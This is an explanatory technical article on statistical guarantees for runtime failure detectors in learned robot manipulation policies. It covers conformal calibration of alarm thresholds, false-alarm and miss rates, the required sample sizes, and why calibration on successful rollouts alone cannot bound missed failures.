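# Statistical guarantees for detecting failures of learned robot policies at runtime, and the labelled successes and failures they need

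## Rollouts, alarms and the error rates a guarantee can bound

Many robots now act on learned policies. A policy is a controller that turns observations, such as camera images and joint angles, into actions. A learned policy is usually a neural network trained on human demonstrations rather than programmed by hand. Such policies can fold towels and pass tools from one arm to another, but they also fail, often in ways nobody listed beforehand. A runtime failure detector is a separate program that monitors the policy while it acts and raises an alarm when the attempt seems to be failing. The robot can then stop, switch to a backup controller or call a person.

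A detector can raise a false alarm during an attempt that would have succeeded, or miss a failure by raising no alarm during an attempt that fails. *ReAP* (2026), a detector for robot manipulation, aims to catch failed executions as early as possible while limiting false alarms on successful ones, a goal most of the field would accept. A statistical guarantee is a proven upper limit on how often one of these errors happens. It usually comes from conformal prediction, which sets the alarm threshold from the ranks of the scores that earlier, labelled attempts received. The limit then holds for any distribution of scores. Limiting false alarms requires labelled successes, while limiting missed failures requires labelled failures, which are scarce when the policy is good.

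### From a robot arm to an alarm

Consider an arm that has to pick up a square piece and put it on a peg. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, show how many ways a single trained policy found to get this wrong. Sometimes the gripper never picked the square up. Sometimes the square slipped out, early or late in the move, and sometimes it ended up on the peg at a tilt. At each query their policy receives image features and the state of the robot and generates a short sequence of actions. The robot executes the first few and queries the policy again. The generation is random, so two attempts from the same starting position can end differently. (A policy that also takes a written instruction as input goes by the name of vision-language-action model, or VLA.)

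A rollout is one attempt at a task, from the start to the end or a time-out. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) end a rollout when the robot reaches a goal state, first enters an unsafe state, or has done neither within a fixed number of steps. The time-out matters for the peg task because an arm that never grips the square may fail to finish without doing anything visibly wrong.

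Afterwards a person, or a script in simulation, labels the whole rollout a success or a failure. This outcome label doesn't show when things went wrong. Marking the failure onset, the moment when the decisive mistake becomes apparent or a human would take over, takes more work. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, averaged three annotators' judgements to place the onset in some of their failed rollouts.

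At each step the detector computes a failure score, which is higher when failure looks more likely. Detectors compute this score in very different ways. The score that worked best for Xu and colleagues measures how unusual the current observation is compared with those in successful demonstrations. Huang and colleagues model how camera images change over a short stretch of successful surgery and score departures from that pattern. *ReAP* also learns from failures, using only outcome labels. Its training target is 0 at every step of a successful rollout and rises linearly from 0 to 1 over a failed one. The score need not be a probability of failure, since conformal prediction uses only the order of the scores.

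The detector raises an alarm at the first step t where its score S(t) exceeds the threshold η(t), which may stay fixed or vary over time. In the peg task, Xu and colleagues saw the score jump, as hoped, when the gripper lost its hold on the square.

With a fixed threshold η, a rollout contains an alarm exactly when its peak score, the maximum of S(t) over all steps, exceeds η. With a varying threshold η(t), it contains one exactly when the maximum of S(t) − η(t) exceeds zero. Either way, one number per rollout determines whether the detector raised an alarm, which makes the statistics tractable. The steps of a rollout depend heavily on each other, but as Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) point out in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, each rollout can be treated as a single datum, and these data are independent when the environments are.

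A detector's false-alarm rate can be much higher per rollout than per step. Suppose a detector wrongly crossed its threshold at 5% of the steps in successful rollouts, independently from step to step. A successful rollout of 100 steps would then contain at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. Real scores are correlated from one step to the next, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still exceed 5%. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) accordingly defines the false-positive rate as the probability of an alarm at any point during a new successful trajectory. *FailureSpot* (2026), a detector for VLAs, has results both per time step and per trajectory, and its per-step accuracy is not the probability that it classifies a rollout correctly.

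### Five rates and their denominators

Each rollout succeeds or fails, and the detector either raises an alarm or stays silent, which gives four possible results. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 attempts at the peg task, 900 succeed and 100 fail. The detector raises an alarm in 5% of the successes and stays silent in 30% of the failures.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 45 | 855 | 900 |
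| Failure | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

Five different error rates come out of these counts, and the 30 silent failures appear in three of them over three different denominators.

| Rate | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | false alarms / successful rollouts = 45/900 | 5% |
| Miss rate | silent failures / failed rollouts = 30/100 | 30% |
| Unwarned failures among all rollouts | silent failures / all rollouts = 30/1,000 | 3% |
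| Probability of failure given an alarm | failures with an alarm / all alarms = 70/115 | 61% |
| Probability of failure given silence | silent failures / all silent rollouts = 30/885 | 3.4% |

The miss rate as defined here ignores timing, so an alarm at the last step of a failed rollout, with the square already on the floor, still counts as a detection. The early detection rate counts only the failed rollouts in which the alarm comes at or before the onset. Published figures use other conventions. Farid and colleagues count an alarm as a detection only if it precedes the failure. Huang and colleagues count a detection only if the score is above the threshold at or after the annotated onset, and they list earlier alarms separately. An alarm that starts well before anything visible has happened and stops before the onset would therefore be a detection for Farid and colleagues but a miss for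 Huang and colleagues.

An operator standing next to the arm does not yet know how the rollout will end, and so cares most about the probability of failure given what the detector has just done. In the example an alarm raises that probability from 10% to 61%, and silence to the end of the rollout lowers it to 3.4%. Both figures depend on the failure prevalence, the share of all rollouts that fail. With prevalence p, false-alarm rate α and miss rate β,

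P(failure | alarm) = p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α],

P(failure | silence) = pβ / [pβ + (1 − p)(1 − α)].

If a better policy lowers p to 3% while α and β stay the same, only about 30% of alarms are correct. The detector is no worse than before, but there are fewer failures to detect, and successful rollouts still trigger false alarms at the same rate.

Test sets can hide this because researchers often deliberately include many failures. Huang and colleagues evaluated their detector on 320 failed and 80 successful rollouts. With the wrist camera, it caught 306 of the failures and raised 2 false alarms, so 306 of its 308 alarms were correct. In separate undisturbed runs, however, their policies failed in 21 of 80 attempts, a failure prevalence of about 26%. With the same false-alarm and miss rates, about 93% of alarms would be correct at that prevalence, and about 67% at a prevalence of 5%.

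The miss rate depends on the kinds of failure in the sample, though not on the prevalence of failure. The experimenters induced 230 of the 320 failures, for instance by blurring the image or nudging the tissue. The detector caught 98.7% of those, compared with 87.8% of the other 90, which the policies produced unaided.

The choice of denominator can also make a guarantee worthless. Suppose a vendor promises that at most 5% of all rollouts will fail without an alarm, and the policy fails 3% of the time. A detector that never raises an alarm keeps this promise while missing every failure. The share of rollouts that fail without an alarm is pβ, so a bound on the miss rate β also bounds that share. Dividing a bound on that share by p gives a bound on the miss rate, but here 5% divided by 3% is more than 1, so the promise doesn't limit the miss rate at all. To establish a miss rate of at most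 30% for this policy, the vendor would have to bound that share at 0.9%.

Overall error has the same weakness, which is why Farid and colleagues derive separate bounds for the two classes. At a prevalence of 3%, the detector with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 30% miss rate makes 57.5 mistakes per 1,000 rollouts on average (48.5 false alarms and 9 misses). The detector that never raises an alarm makes 30, so it has the lower overall error even though it detects no failures.

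A guarantee on either the false-alarm rate or the miss rate is informative only alongside a figure for the other, because a trivial system can meet either guarantee alone. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) note in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* that a system that always warns has a miss rate of 0% and a false-alarm rate of 100%, and that a system that never warns has the reverse.

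Whether a guarantee should bound the miss rate or the false-alarm rate depends on which error does more harm. *SAFE* (2025), which presents another detector for VLAs, describes missed failures as potentially far more catastrophic than false alarms in safety-critical settings, and Luo and colleagues prioritize the miss rate for the same reason. It is less obvious which error is worse when every alarm interrupts a surgical operation, and Huang and colleagues list disruptive false alarms among the difficulties of surgical monitoring.

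### Exchangeability and the rank of a new score

Inferring anything about the next rollout from past ones requires assuming that they are alike in some respect. Conformal prediction assumes that they are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeability does not require independence. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives sampling without replacement from a finite pool as another example. If a laboratory records 200 successful peg rollouts and picks 100 of them at random, the random choice makes the chosen and remaining rollouts exchangeable, even if the lighting drifted during the recording. It does not make them exchangeable with a rollout recorded next month under different lighting.

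The false-alarm rate concerns successes and the miss rate concerns failures, so the assumption has to hold within the relevant class, either between past successes and the next success or between past failures and the next failure. It holds when whole rollouts are independent draws from one distribution, because the failed rollouts are then independent draws from the distribution of failures. Feldman and colleagues rely on this when they treat the unsafe end states of their rollouts as a sample from the policy's distribution of errors.

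The bound also holds if each new case is separately exchangeable with the calibration set. Luo and colleagues illustrate this with driving data. Their training snippets come from many different scenes, while the test snippets may all come from one scene and so resemble each other. Each test snippet on its own is still exchangeable with the training snippets, so the bound applies to it, but misses can arrive in clusters. This clustering matters little to a driver who faces one dangerous situation in a lifetime, but it matters more to a company with a large fleet.

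The method is based on an argument about ranks. The calibration set consists of n labelled rollouts of one class that were not used to train the score. The method reduces each rollout to a single number, such as its peak score. Let M₁, …, Mₙ be these numbers, and let Mₙ₊₁ be the number for a new rollout of the same class. The argument assumes that all n + 1 rollouts are exchangeable and that no two of the numbers are equal.

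Now suppose someone reveals the n + 1 values but not which rollout each belongs to. By exchangeability, all (n + 1)! ways of assigning the values to the rollouts are equally likely. In exactly n! of them the new rollout receives the smallest value, in another n! it receives the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. Each rank therefore has probability n!/(n + 1)! = 1/(n + 1). Write M₍ₖ₎ for the k-th smallest of the n calibration numbers. The new number is at most M₍ₖ₎ exactly when its rank among all n + 1 is k or lower, so

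P(Mₙ₊₁ ≤ M₍ₖ₎) = k/(n + 1).

With nine calibration rollouts, the new score exceeds the largest of the nine with probability 1/10 and the second largest with probability 2/10. The denominator is n + 1 because the new rollout could also rank highest. Using only the calibration scores would give an estimate of zero for the first probability, since none of them exceeds their own maximum. A threshold near the top of the successful rollouts' scores therefore limits false alarms, and one near the bottom of the failed rollouts' scores limits misses.

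With ties, the probability that Mₙ₊₁ ≤ M₍ₖ₎ is at least k/(n + 1), rather than exactly equal to it. The limit on false alarms still holds if an alarm requires a score strictly above the threshold, as in the detector of Huang and colleagues. *FailureSpot* also raises an alarm when the score equals the threshold, which could push false alarms above the limit if the score takes only a few values. With a continuous score, the two rules practically never differ.

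The derivation assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the score, so the same equation would hold if a random number generator replaced the detector. A poor score instead raises the error rate that the threshold was not chosen to control. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, worse scores raised the false-alarm rate, but the guaranteed miss rate still held.

The probability k/(n + 1) is an average over random draws of both the new rollout and the calibration set. A marginal guarantee bounds the error rate averaged over possible calibration sets, so the threshold from any one set can have a higher error rate. A high-confidence guarantee bounds the error rate of the particular threshold obtained, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove high-confidence guarantees for independent draws from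 one distribution and warn that exchangeability alone is not enough.

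## Bounding false alarms with successful rollouts

Detectors calibrated only on successful rollouts differ in which number they use to summarize each rollout, and in whether their threshold stays constant or changes as the task progresses.

### A constant threshold from peak scores

Suppose a laboratory has a calibration set of n successful rollouts and wants a future success to trigger a false alarm with probability at most α. It runs the detector over each recorded rollout, notes the peak score and sorts the n peaks from lowest to highest. The threshold η is the k-th smallest peak, M₍ₖ₎, with

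k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. A new success triggers an alarm only if its own peak exceeds M₍ₖ₎. By the rank argument this happens with probability at most 1 − k/(n + 1), and rounding up keeps that at or below α.

With 50 successes and α = 5%, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 48.45, so k is 49. The threshold is then the second-highest of the 50 peaks, and a new success exceeds it with probability 2/51, about 3.9%. With 19 successes, the threshold is the highest peak and the probability is exactly 5%. With 18 successes, k is still 19, but there are only 18 peaks. A new success exceeds the highest of them with probability 1/19, or 5.3%, so only an infinite threshold guarantees the 5% limit, and the detector never raises an alarm. A 5% bound therefore requires at least 19 successes, and a 1% bound at least 99.

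Ranking the peaks bounds false alarms over the whole rollout. Setting a separate threshold for each step, at the 95% quantile of the calibration scores for that step, limits how many successes exceed the threshold at any one step, but not how many exceed it at some point in the rollout. Suppose every successful attempt at the peg task lasts 100 steps, and the score jumps once from 1 to 5, for a single step, when the square first touches the peg. If the jump is equally likely to come at any step, only 1% of successes have a score of 5 at a given step, so the 95% quantile is 1 throughout and every success triggers a false alarm. The peaks are all 5, so a threshold set from them would produce no false alarms.

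The current line of detectors calibrated on successes alone goes back to STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency), which Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*. STAC is designed for policies that, like the one in the peg task, plan several actions ahead but replan after the first few, so that consecutive plans overlap. At each query, it samples many plans and measures how far the distribution of actions for the overlapping steps has moved since the previous query. The distance is small if the plans keep passing an obstacle on the left and large if they switch between left and right. The failure score is the sum of these distances since the start of the rollout. Because no distance is negative, the sum never falls, so the peak score of each calibration rollout is its final value.

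A running total picks up slight but persistent jitter that no single step would reveal. It also grows with time, and failures tend to last longer than successes because they often run to the time-out instead of ending when the task is done. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, concluded that cumulative scores detect failures mainly by their length, and therefore late. When Xu and colleagues ran STAC on the peg task, the average alarm came at step 352, although successful rollouts averaged 151 steps.

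Agia and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of 50 successful rollouts in simulation. On a task in which two mobile robots close a box, STAC detected 99% of the failures and raised false alarms in 6% of the successes. It detected only 44% in tests dominated by failures in which the policy erred steadily, for instance by drifting away from the object without any change of plan. To catch more of these failures, the researchers added a vision-language model that checks the video for progress on the task, and stopped the robot if either monitor raised an alarm. This raised the detection rate to 93% and the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. The bound doesn't extend to the added monitor, whose outputs have no calibrated threshold. On the box task under familiar conditions, STAC alone raised false alarms in 6% of successes, the vision-language model in 11%, and the pair in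 14%.

The window over which the score is summed can change the results a good deal. On a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, Agia and colleagues report that STAC has a balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of successes without an alarm) above 90%. Römer and colleagues tested STAC on rollouts from the same dataset and got 71%. They summed the distances over 15 queries instead of the whole rollout, which removes most of the advantage the score gets from the length of failures. They also averaged over several target levels, so the window may not explain the whole difference.

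In their one real-robot experiment, where the robot had to push a chair under a table, Agia and colleagues again set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from successful rollouts, but they had only ten successes. No percentile of ten scores can exceed the largest, and a new success has a 1/11 (9%) chance of scoring above the largest, so the 5% bound did not hold for this threshold. In the test, STAC detected eight of ten failures and raised a false alarm on one of ten successes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 44.5% for the true false-alarm rate.

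### How the realised rate varies between calibration sets

The realised false-alarm rate is the probability that a new successful rollout crosses the threshold computed from one particular calibration set. A marginal guarantee bounds only the average of this rate over calibration sets. The spread of the rate is easy to calculate for n = 19 and α = 5%.

Let q be the level that the peaks of exactly 10% of all successful rollouts exceed. The realised rate is above 10% exactly when the threshold lies below q. Since the threshold is the highest of the 19 calibration peaks, all 19 of them must then lie below q. Each does so with probability 0.9. If the rollouts are independent and the scores continuous, all 19 do so with probability 0.9¹⁹, about 13.5%. Replacing 10% with any other rate x gives

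P(realised rate > x) = (1 − x)¹⁹,

which is the Beta(1, 19) distribution. Its mean is 5%, as the marginal guarantee requires, but its median is 3.6%. Most laboratories would get a threshold that is better than promised, while about 38% would get one that is worse, and 1.4% would see false alarms in more than a fifth of their successes. Nothing in the calibration scores themselves reveals which kind of set a laboratory has drawn.

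With n successes and the threshold at the k-th smallest score, the realised false-alarm rate follows Beta(n + 1 − k, k). More successes make it less variable. The average is 5% with 19, 99 or 199 successes, but the chance of a realised rate above 10% falls from 13.5% with 19 to 2.5% with 99 and 0.4% with 199. For the ten chair-pushing successes, with the threshold at the largest score, that chance is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.

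If the threshold is set at the highest peak among n successful rollouts, its false-alarm rate exceeds 5% with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. So 59 successes are enough to claim, with 95% confidence, that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. That is about three times as many as the marginal guarantee requires. The highest of 59 peaks tends to be a high threshold, so the average false-alarm rate is only 1/60, but the detector will miss more failures.

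### A threshold that follows the task

A constant threshold has to lie above the highest scores in a normal rollout. If the scores of successes are always high while the gripper closes and low while the arm carries the square, a failure during carrying can double the score without reaching the threshold. A threshold that rises and falls with the usual scores is less likely to miss such a failure.

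Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021), in *The Importance of Being a Band*, developed a conformal method for whole curves, which detector designers have since adapted to failure scores. The laboratory splits its successes at random into two groups. From the first group it computes the mean score μ(t) at each step and a width function s(t), which sets how much room the threshold leaves at different steps. For each rollout j in the second group it then computes the largest scaled deviation above the mean,

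Dⱼ = max over t of [Sⱼ(t) − μ(t)] / s(t).

If the second group contains l rollouts, let h be the ⌈(l + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of the l deviations. The threshold is

η(t) = μ(t) + h·s(t).

A new success crosses this threshold at some step if and only if its largest deviation exceeds h. With μ(t) and s(t) computed from the first group, the new deviation and the l calibration deviations are exchangeable, so the rank argument used for the peaks applies to them too. For continuous scores, Diquigiovanni and colleagues prove that a new curve leaves the band with probability exactly ⌊(l + 1)α⌋/(l + 1), where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. They also note that no finite band exists if α is below 1/(l + 1). A 5% bound therefore requires at least 19 successes in the second group alone, so a laboratory that splits 30 successes evenly has too few, with only 15 in that group.

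The split is necessary because a mean that included the rollouts used to determine h would lie closer to them than to a new rollout, making their deviations too small and the threshold too low. The choice of s(t) does not affect the bound as long as s(t) is computed from only the first group. A constant s(t) puts the threshold the same distance above the mean at every step. Xu and colleagues also use an adaptive s(t), the largest distance from the mean at each step after leaving out the most extreme rollouts, so the band is wider where successful rollouts differ more.

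Their printed formula reverses the sign of the deviation, giving μ(t) − S(t). This measures how far a rollout's score falls below the mean, whereas a false alarm depends on how far it rises above. In the peg example, with its single jump from 1 to 5, the mean over many successes is 1.04 at every step. The largest drop below the mean is 0.04, so the printed formula sets the threshold at 1.08, and every success crosses it. With the correct sign, the largest deviation is 3.96 and the threshold is 5, which no success exceeds. The error may be a misprint that isn't in the code, but anyone who implements the printed formula loses the guarantee. Römer and colleagues use the absolute difference between score and mean, which is valid for an upper threshold but a little looser than necessary, since unusually low scores also widen the band.

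Both groups of researchers also describe h as the plain 1 − α quantile of the deviations, which has rank ⌈l(1 − α)⌉ instead of ⌈(l + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The difference matters only for small calibration sets. The following table lists some of the set sizes that Xu and colleagues used to set the band width, the first three on real robots and the last two in simulation. The percentages assume the correct sign, continuous scores and a target of 5%.

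| Successes that set the width | Average false-alarm rate, plain quantile | Average false-alarm rate, corrected quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1/13 = 7.7% | no finite threshold |
| 18 | 1/19 = 5.3% | no finite threshold |
| 23 | 2/24 = 8.3% | 1/24 = 4.2% |
| 82 | 5/83 = 6.0% | 4/83 = 4.8% |
| 629 | 32/630 = 5.1% | 31/630 = 4.9% |

In simulation the correction hardly changes anything. On real robots the second group never had more than 23 successes, and for most of the group sizes used, no finite threshold could have met the 5% target. With 23 successes and the plain quantile, the realised false-alarm rate would exceed 10% in about 32% of calibration sets. Xu and colleagues noticed that changing α between 1% and 10% made little difference on hardware, because with so few rollouts the threshold often comes from the same rollout at different values of α.

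Successful rollouts also end at different times, which complicates a band because it needs a mean at every step up to the time-out, including late steps that few successes reach. A constant threshold avoids this problem because it uses only each rollout's highest score, however many steps the rollout has. For a band, one remedy is to pad finished rollouts, for instance by repeating the last score until the time-out. The bound still holds if the same rule applies to every rollout, because each success still yields one number computed in the same way. Padding cannot add false alarms beyond those the bound allows for, because the detector stops when the real rollout does. The laboratory can also take the largest deviation over the real steps only, provided it extends μ(t) and s(t) to late steps by a rule that does not depend on the second group.

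Neither remedy helps with differences in timing. Römer and colleagues point out that a time-varying threshold assumes that events happen at similar times in every success. If the policy needs a second attempt to grip the square, it is still in the noisy gripping phase when most successes have reached the quiet carrying phase, and the score can cross the threshold although nothing is wrong. If enough calibration successes behave this way, h grows to cover them and the band loses its advantage.

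The evidence for time-varying bands is mixed. When Xu and colleagues gave STAC such a band on the peg task, its average alarm moved from step 352 to step 119, before a typical successful rollout ends, and its weighted accuracy rose from 0.38 to 0.76. On a can-moving task with a displaced camera, the same change cut weighted accuracy from 0.26 to 0.05.

### Familiar thresholds in new conditions

Xu and colleagues combined the band with scores learned from successful demonstrations, in a detector called FAIL-Detect. Their best score uses a neural network trained to turn the observations in the demonstrations into standard normal noise. The network turns an unfamiliar observation into something unlike typical noise, and the squared length of its output is the failure score. One evaluation takes about 0.04 seconds on the peg task, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC, which has to sample 256 plans.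 Xu and colleagues omitted STAC from the hardware tests because it was too slow to run in real time.

They compared this score with eight others on four simulated tasks and on a two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. The best score in each test averaged a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. A balanced accuracy of 76% could mean that the detector catches 57% of failures with 5% false alarms, or 90% of failures with 38% false alarms. These averages somewhat overstate the method's performance, because the best score for each test was picked after the results were known, and a user has to choose one beforehand. The noise-based score would be a sensible choice, since it performed best in 7 of the 12 hardware comparisons.

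Some tests changed the conditions after calibration. In simulation, the researchers moved the camera up by 10 centimetres during the rollout, and bands calibrated on undisturbed successes still worked well. On the real robot, they started the folding task with a crumpled towel and a blue spatula beside it, and replaced the white or grey cleaning towel with a green one. With bands calibrated on familiar conditions, most scores did worse after these changes, and in some cases nearly every successful rollout triggered a false alarm.

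This does not contradict the theorem, because the new successes were not exchangeable with the old ones. The robot still completed the task in these rollouts, but often slowly or with jerky movements, and the scores were higher than in familiar successes. Xu and colleagues suggest that such rollouts should perhaps count as failures. That may be reasonable if the job requires smooth motion. But if the job is only to fold the towel, relabelling the rollouts would lower the reported false-alarm rate while the operator was interrupted just as often.

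Their other answer was to calibrate a separate band on successes from each new setting, which they found generally worked better on the real robot. But successes are scarce in settings where the policy struggles. With the crumpled towel, the policy succeeded in only 58% of 50 attempts. The band for that setting used 4 successes for the mean and 13 for the width, but a 5% bound requires 19 for the width. That would bring the total to 23 successes, or about 40 attempts at that success rate, and a person has to set up and label each attempt. Adding another distractor to the table could mean repeating this work.

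### Requiring two alarms

A policy may work well despite an unfamiliar observation, such as a green towel. Römer and colleagues' detector, FIPER, therefore raises an alarm only when a second score is also high.

The first score measures how unfamiliar the observations are. A small network learns to reproduce the outputs of another, randomly initialised network on observations from successful rollouts, and its error tends to be larger on observations unlike those. The second score measures how scattered the policy's sampled actions are. FIPER samples a batch of action sequences, divides the space of predicted gripper positions into cells and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram. The entropy is low if the samples cluster around a few options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or right, and high if they scatter. FIPER sums each score over a sliding window of recent queries and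 raises an alarm when both sums exceed their thresholds at the same step.

Requiring both alarms preserves the false-alarm bound. For a successful rollout, let A be the event that the observation score crosses its threshold at some step, B the event that the action score crosses its own threshold at some step, and C the event that both are above their thresholds at the same step. C cannot occur without A, nor without B, so

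P(C) ≤ min{P(A), P(B)} ≤ α

if each threshold separately has a false-alarm rate of at most α. The two scores may depend on each other in any way. The printed proof by Römer and colleagues compares the probabilities of a joint and a single alarm at each step. That comparison alone would not bound the probability over a whole rollout, but the inclusion of the events does.

In failed rollouts, a joint alarm, which requires both scores to cross their thresholds, misses every failure that either score alone would miss. Its miss rate is therefore at least the larger of the separate miss rates, β₁ and β₂. It can reach 100% even when each score detects every failure on its own, for example if one is above its threshold only from step 30 to step 40 and the other only from step 60 to step 70. If an alarm is instead raised when either score crosses its threshold, the miss rate is at most the smaller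 of β₁ and β₂, but the false-alarm rate can be as high as 2α. To keep the total false-alarm rate within 5%, the designer can allot 2.5% to each score, which requires at least 39 calibration successes instead of 19.

Römer and colleagues tried both rules with three kinds of threshold. One of these, the per-step threshold, treats each step separately, like the quantile rule that failed in the peg example. The results are averages over three simulated tasks, two real tasks, and ten values of α from 1% to 10%.

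| Threshold | False alarms, both scores required | Misses, both scores required | False alarms, either score suffices | Misses, either score suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal band | 16% | 28% | 82% | 2% |
| Constant, from peaks | 13% | 41% | 57% | 7% |
| Per step | 35% | 9% | 95% | 0% |

With the band, requiring both alarms cuts false alarms from 82% to 16% of successes but raises missed detections from 2% to 28% of failures. Both changes are in the direction the proof requires.

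Even the band and the constant threshold had false alarm rates above their targets, which averaged 5.5%. Most of the test rollouts came from changed conditions, where the bound does not apply. The researchers also trained the observation score on the same successes they used for calibration. They acknowledge that the bound strictly requires separate sets, since a network tends to make smaller errors on rollouts it has already seen, which lowers the threshold. Each real task also had only ten calibration successes, too few for a finite threshold with the proper correction at any of the ten values of α except 10%.

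The main results for FIPER use the per-step threshold, which gave the best balance of accuracy and early warning in Römer and colleagues' tests. Its alarms came on average after 30% of the maximum rollout length, compared with 47% for the band. But the bound does not cover the per-step threshold, as they state, and more than a third of successful rollouts triggered a false alarm. The guarantee requires one of the other two thresholds, which missed 28% and 41% of failures. These miss rates are only measurements from the five tasks, because successful rollouts alone cannot bound the miss rate.

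Part of that loss may be avoidable. If two thresholds each allow 5% false alarms, requiring both scores to exceed them usually produces a joint false-alarm rate below 5%, which is stricter than necessary. A designer could calibrate the joint rule directly. At each step, the detector would compute how far each score lies above a provisional threshold, scale both margins to comparable units and keep the smaller one, which is positive only when both scores exceed their thresholds. Ranking the calibration successes by the peak of this smaller margin then gives a threshold that bounds the joint false-alarm rate. The provisional thresholds and the scaling have to come from other rollouts, so the method needs more successes. Römer and colleagues tried a weighted combination of the two normalised scores instead and found no improvement over separate thresholds.

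## Why successful rollouts alone cannot bound missed failures

Römer and colleagues note that a bound on FIPER's missed failures would require failure data, which they chose not to use. A better score or more careful calibration would not have changed this, because a method that uses only successful rollouts cannot guarantee a useful bound on the miss rate without assuming something about what failures look like.

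### How far detection can exceed false alarms

The record of a rollout is everything a detector receives during it, such as images, joint angles and planned actions. Let P₀ be the distribution of records in successful rollouts and P₁ the distribution in failed ones. Any alarm rule defines a set A of records that trigger an alarm. Its false-alarm rate is P₀(A), and its detection rate is P₁(A).

The total variation distance between P₀ and P₁ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of records:

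TV(P₀, P₁) = max over all sets B of |P₁(B) − P₀(B)|.

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no records in common. Since A is one of the sets B,

P₁(A) = P₀(A) + [P₁(A) − P₀(A)]
≤ P₀(A) + TV(P₀, P₁).

The detection rate therefore exceeds the false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance. With a false-alarm rate of α, the miss rate is at least 1 − α − TV(P₀, P₁).

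Suppose a crude detector for the peg task can distinguish only smooth motion, jerky motion and a visible slip. These make up 80%, 19% and 1% of successes, and 30%, 30% and 40% of failures. Raising an alarm for either jerky motion or a slip would flag 70% of failures and 20% of successes. No other rule gives a larger difference, so the total variation distance is 50 percentage points, and a rule with 5% false alarms can detect at most 55% of failures. The best such rule detects about 46%, by raising an alarm at every slip and in a random 4 out of 19 jerky rollouts. Changing the threshold cannot overcome this limit, but a camera that shows more of the gripper might, because it would change the recorded data.

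The inequality also applies to the record up to any given step, so it limits early detection too. At the end of a rollout, an image of the square on the peg may separate successes from failures almost perfectly, but by then the alarm is late. Römer and colleagues had a robot fold a rope into a pretzel shape and caused two of the ten failures by rotating the rope about its own axis, which changes how it bends. The rotation is not visible in the first images, and its effect appears only after the robot has put down one end of the rope. Until then, a detector that relies on the images can hardly catch these failures more often than it raises false alarms.

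### Successes leave the distribution of failures open

The probability of recording a given calibration set of successes does not depend on P₁, the distribution of failures. A guarantee on the miss rate that rests only on these recordings must therefore hold for every possible P₁, including P₁ = P₀, where failures have the same distribution as successes. In that case the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate, so a rule with at most 5% false alarms misses at least 95% of failures.

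The same is true when the method chooses its threshold from the data. Let Â be the set of records that trigger an alarm after calibration on n successes, and let E denote the average over calibration sets. Suppose the method guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most α and a miss rate of at most β, both on average, for all P₀ and P₁. Setting P₁ = P₀ gives

1 − β ≤ E[P₀(Â)] ≤ α,

and therefore α + β ≥ 1. The number of successes does not appear in this result, so a million of them are no more help than 19. High-confidence guarantees run into the same limit. If each of the two bounds holds for at least 95% of calibration sets, both hold together for at least 90% of them, and for any one of those sets the inequality again gives α + β ≥ 1.

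A program that ignores the robot and raises an alarm in 5% of rollouts at random has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 95%, whatever P₀ and P₁ are. No method calibrated on successes alone can guarantee a better combination of these two rates without further assumptions.

The same limit applies in reverse to calibration on failures alone. Failed rollouts don't determine P₀, the distribution of successes, so it could be identical to P₁, the distribution of failures. In that case, a method that guarantees at most 5% misses raises false alarms in at least 95% of successes.

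A score can flag failures less often than successes, which is worse than if the two looked exactly alike. On a block-sorting task, Römer and colleagues found that STAC, which measures how much a policy's plans change between queries, raised an alarm in 9% of failures and 14% of successes. They attribute STAC's difficulties on such tasks to the policy suddenly changing its plan when it settles on one of several good options, which also happens in successful rollouts.

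### When novelty and failure coincide

A threshold set only on successes can still catch nearly every failure if P₀ and P₁ barely overlap and the score reflects the difference, but the successes alone cannot show that it does. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) calibrated several scores on 20 successful rollouts in which a real arm put a green cup in a box, then tested them with a black cup. The best score, an adaptation of FIPER's observation score, which measures how unfamiliar the observations are, reached a balanced accuracy of 91%. They could compute that accuracy only because the test set included 20 labelled failures.

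Such results depend on failures looking unlike successes. Xu and colleagues state this assumption, reasoning that failed trajectories are out of distribution (unlike the training data) because the policy learns from successful demonstrations. But a failure that is absent from the training data may still resemble it. Their learned scores use only the two most recent observations, sometimes with the planned actions. If the arm stops in an ordinary pose above the table, each observation may look normal because only the timing is wrong. Xu and colleagues also noticed that these scores sometimes depend more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper is open, than on the camera images. Such a score could easily miss a square that the gripper releases at the usual moment but at a tilt.

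A detector that treats novelty as a sign of failure misses failures in familiar scenes and raises false alarms when the policy succeeds in new ones. Both cases were common in the three simulated tasks of Römer and colleagues, who changed features such as object size or target position in some test rollouts.

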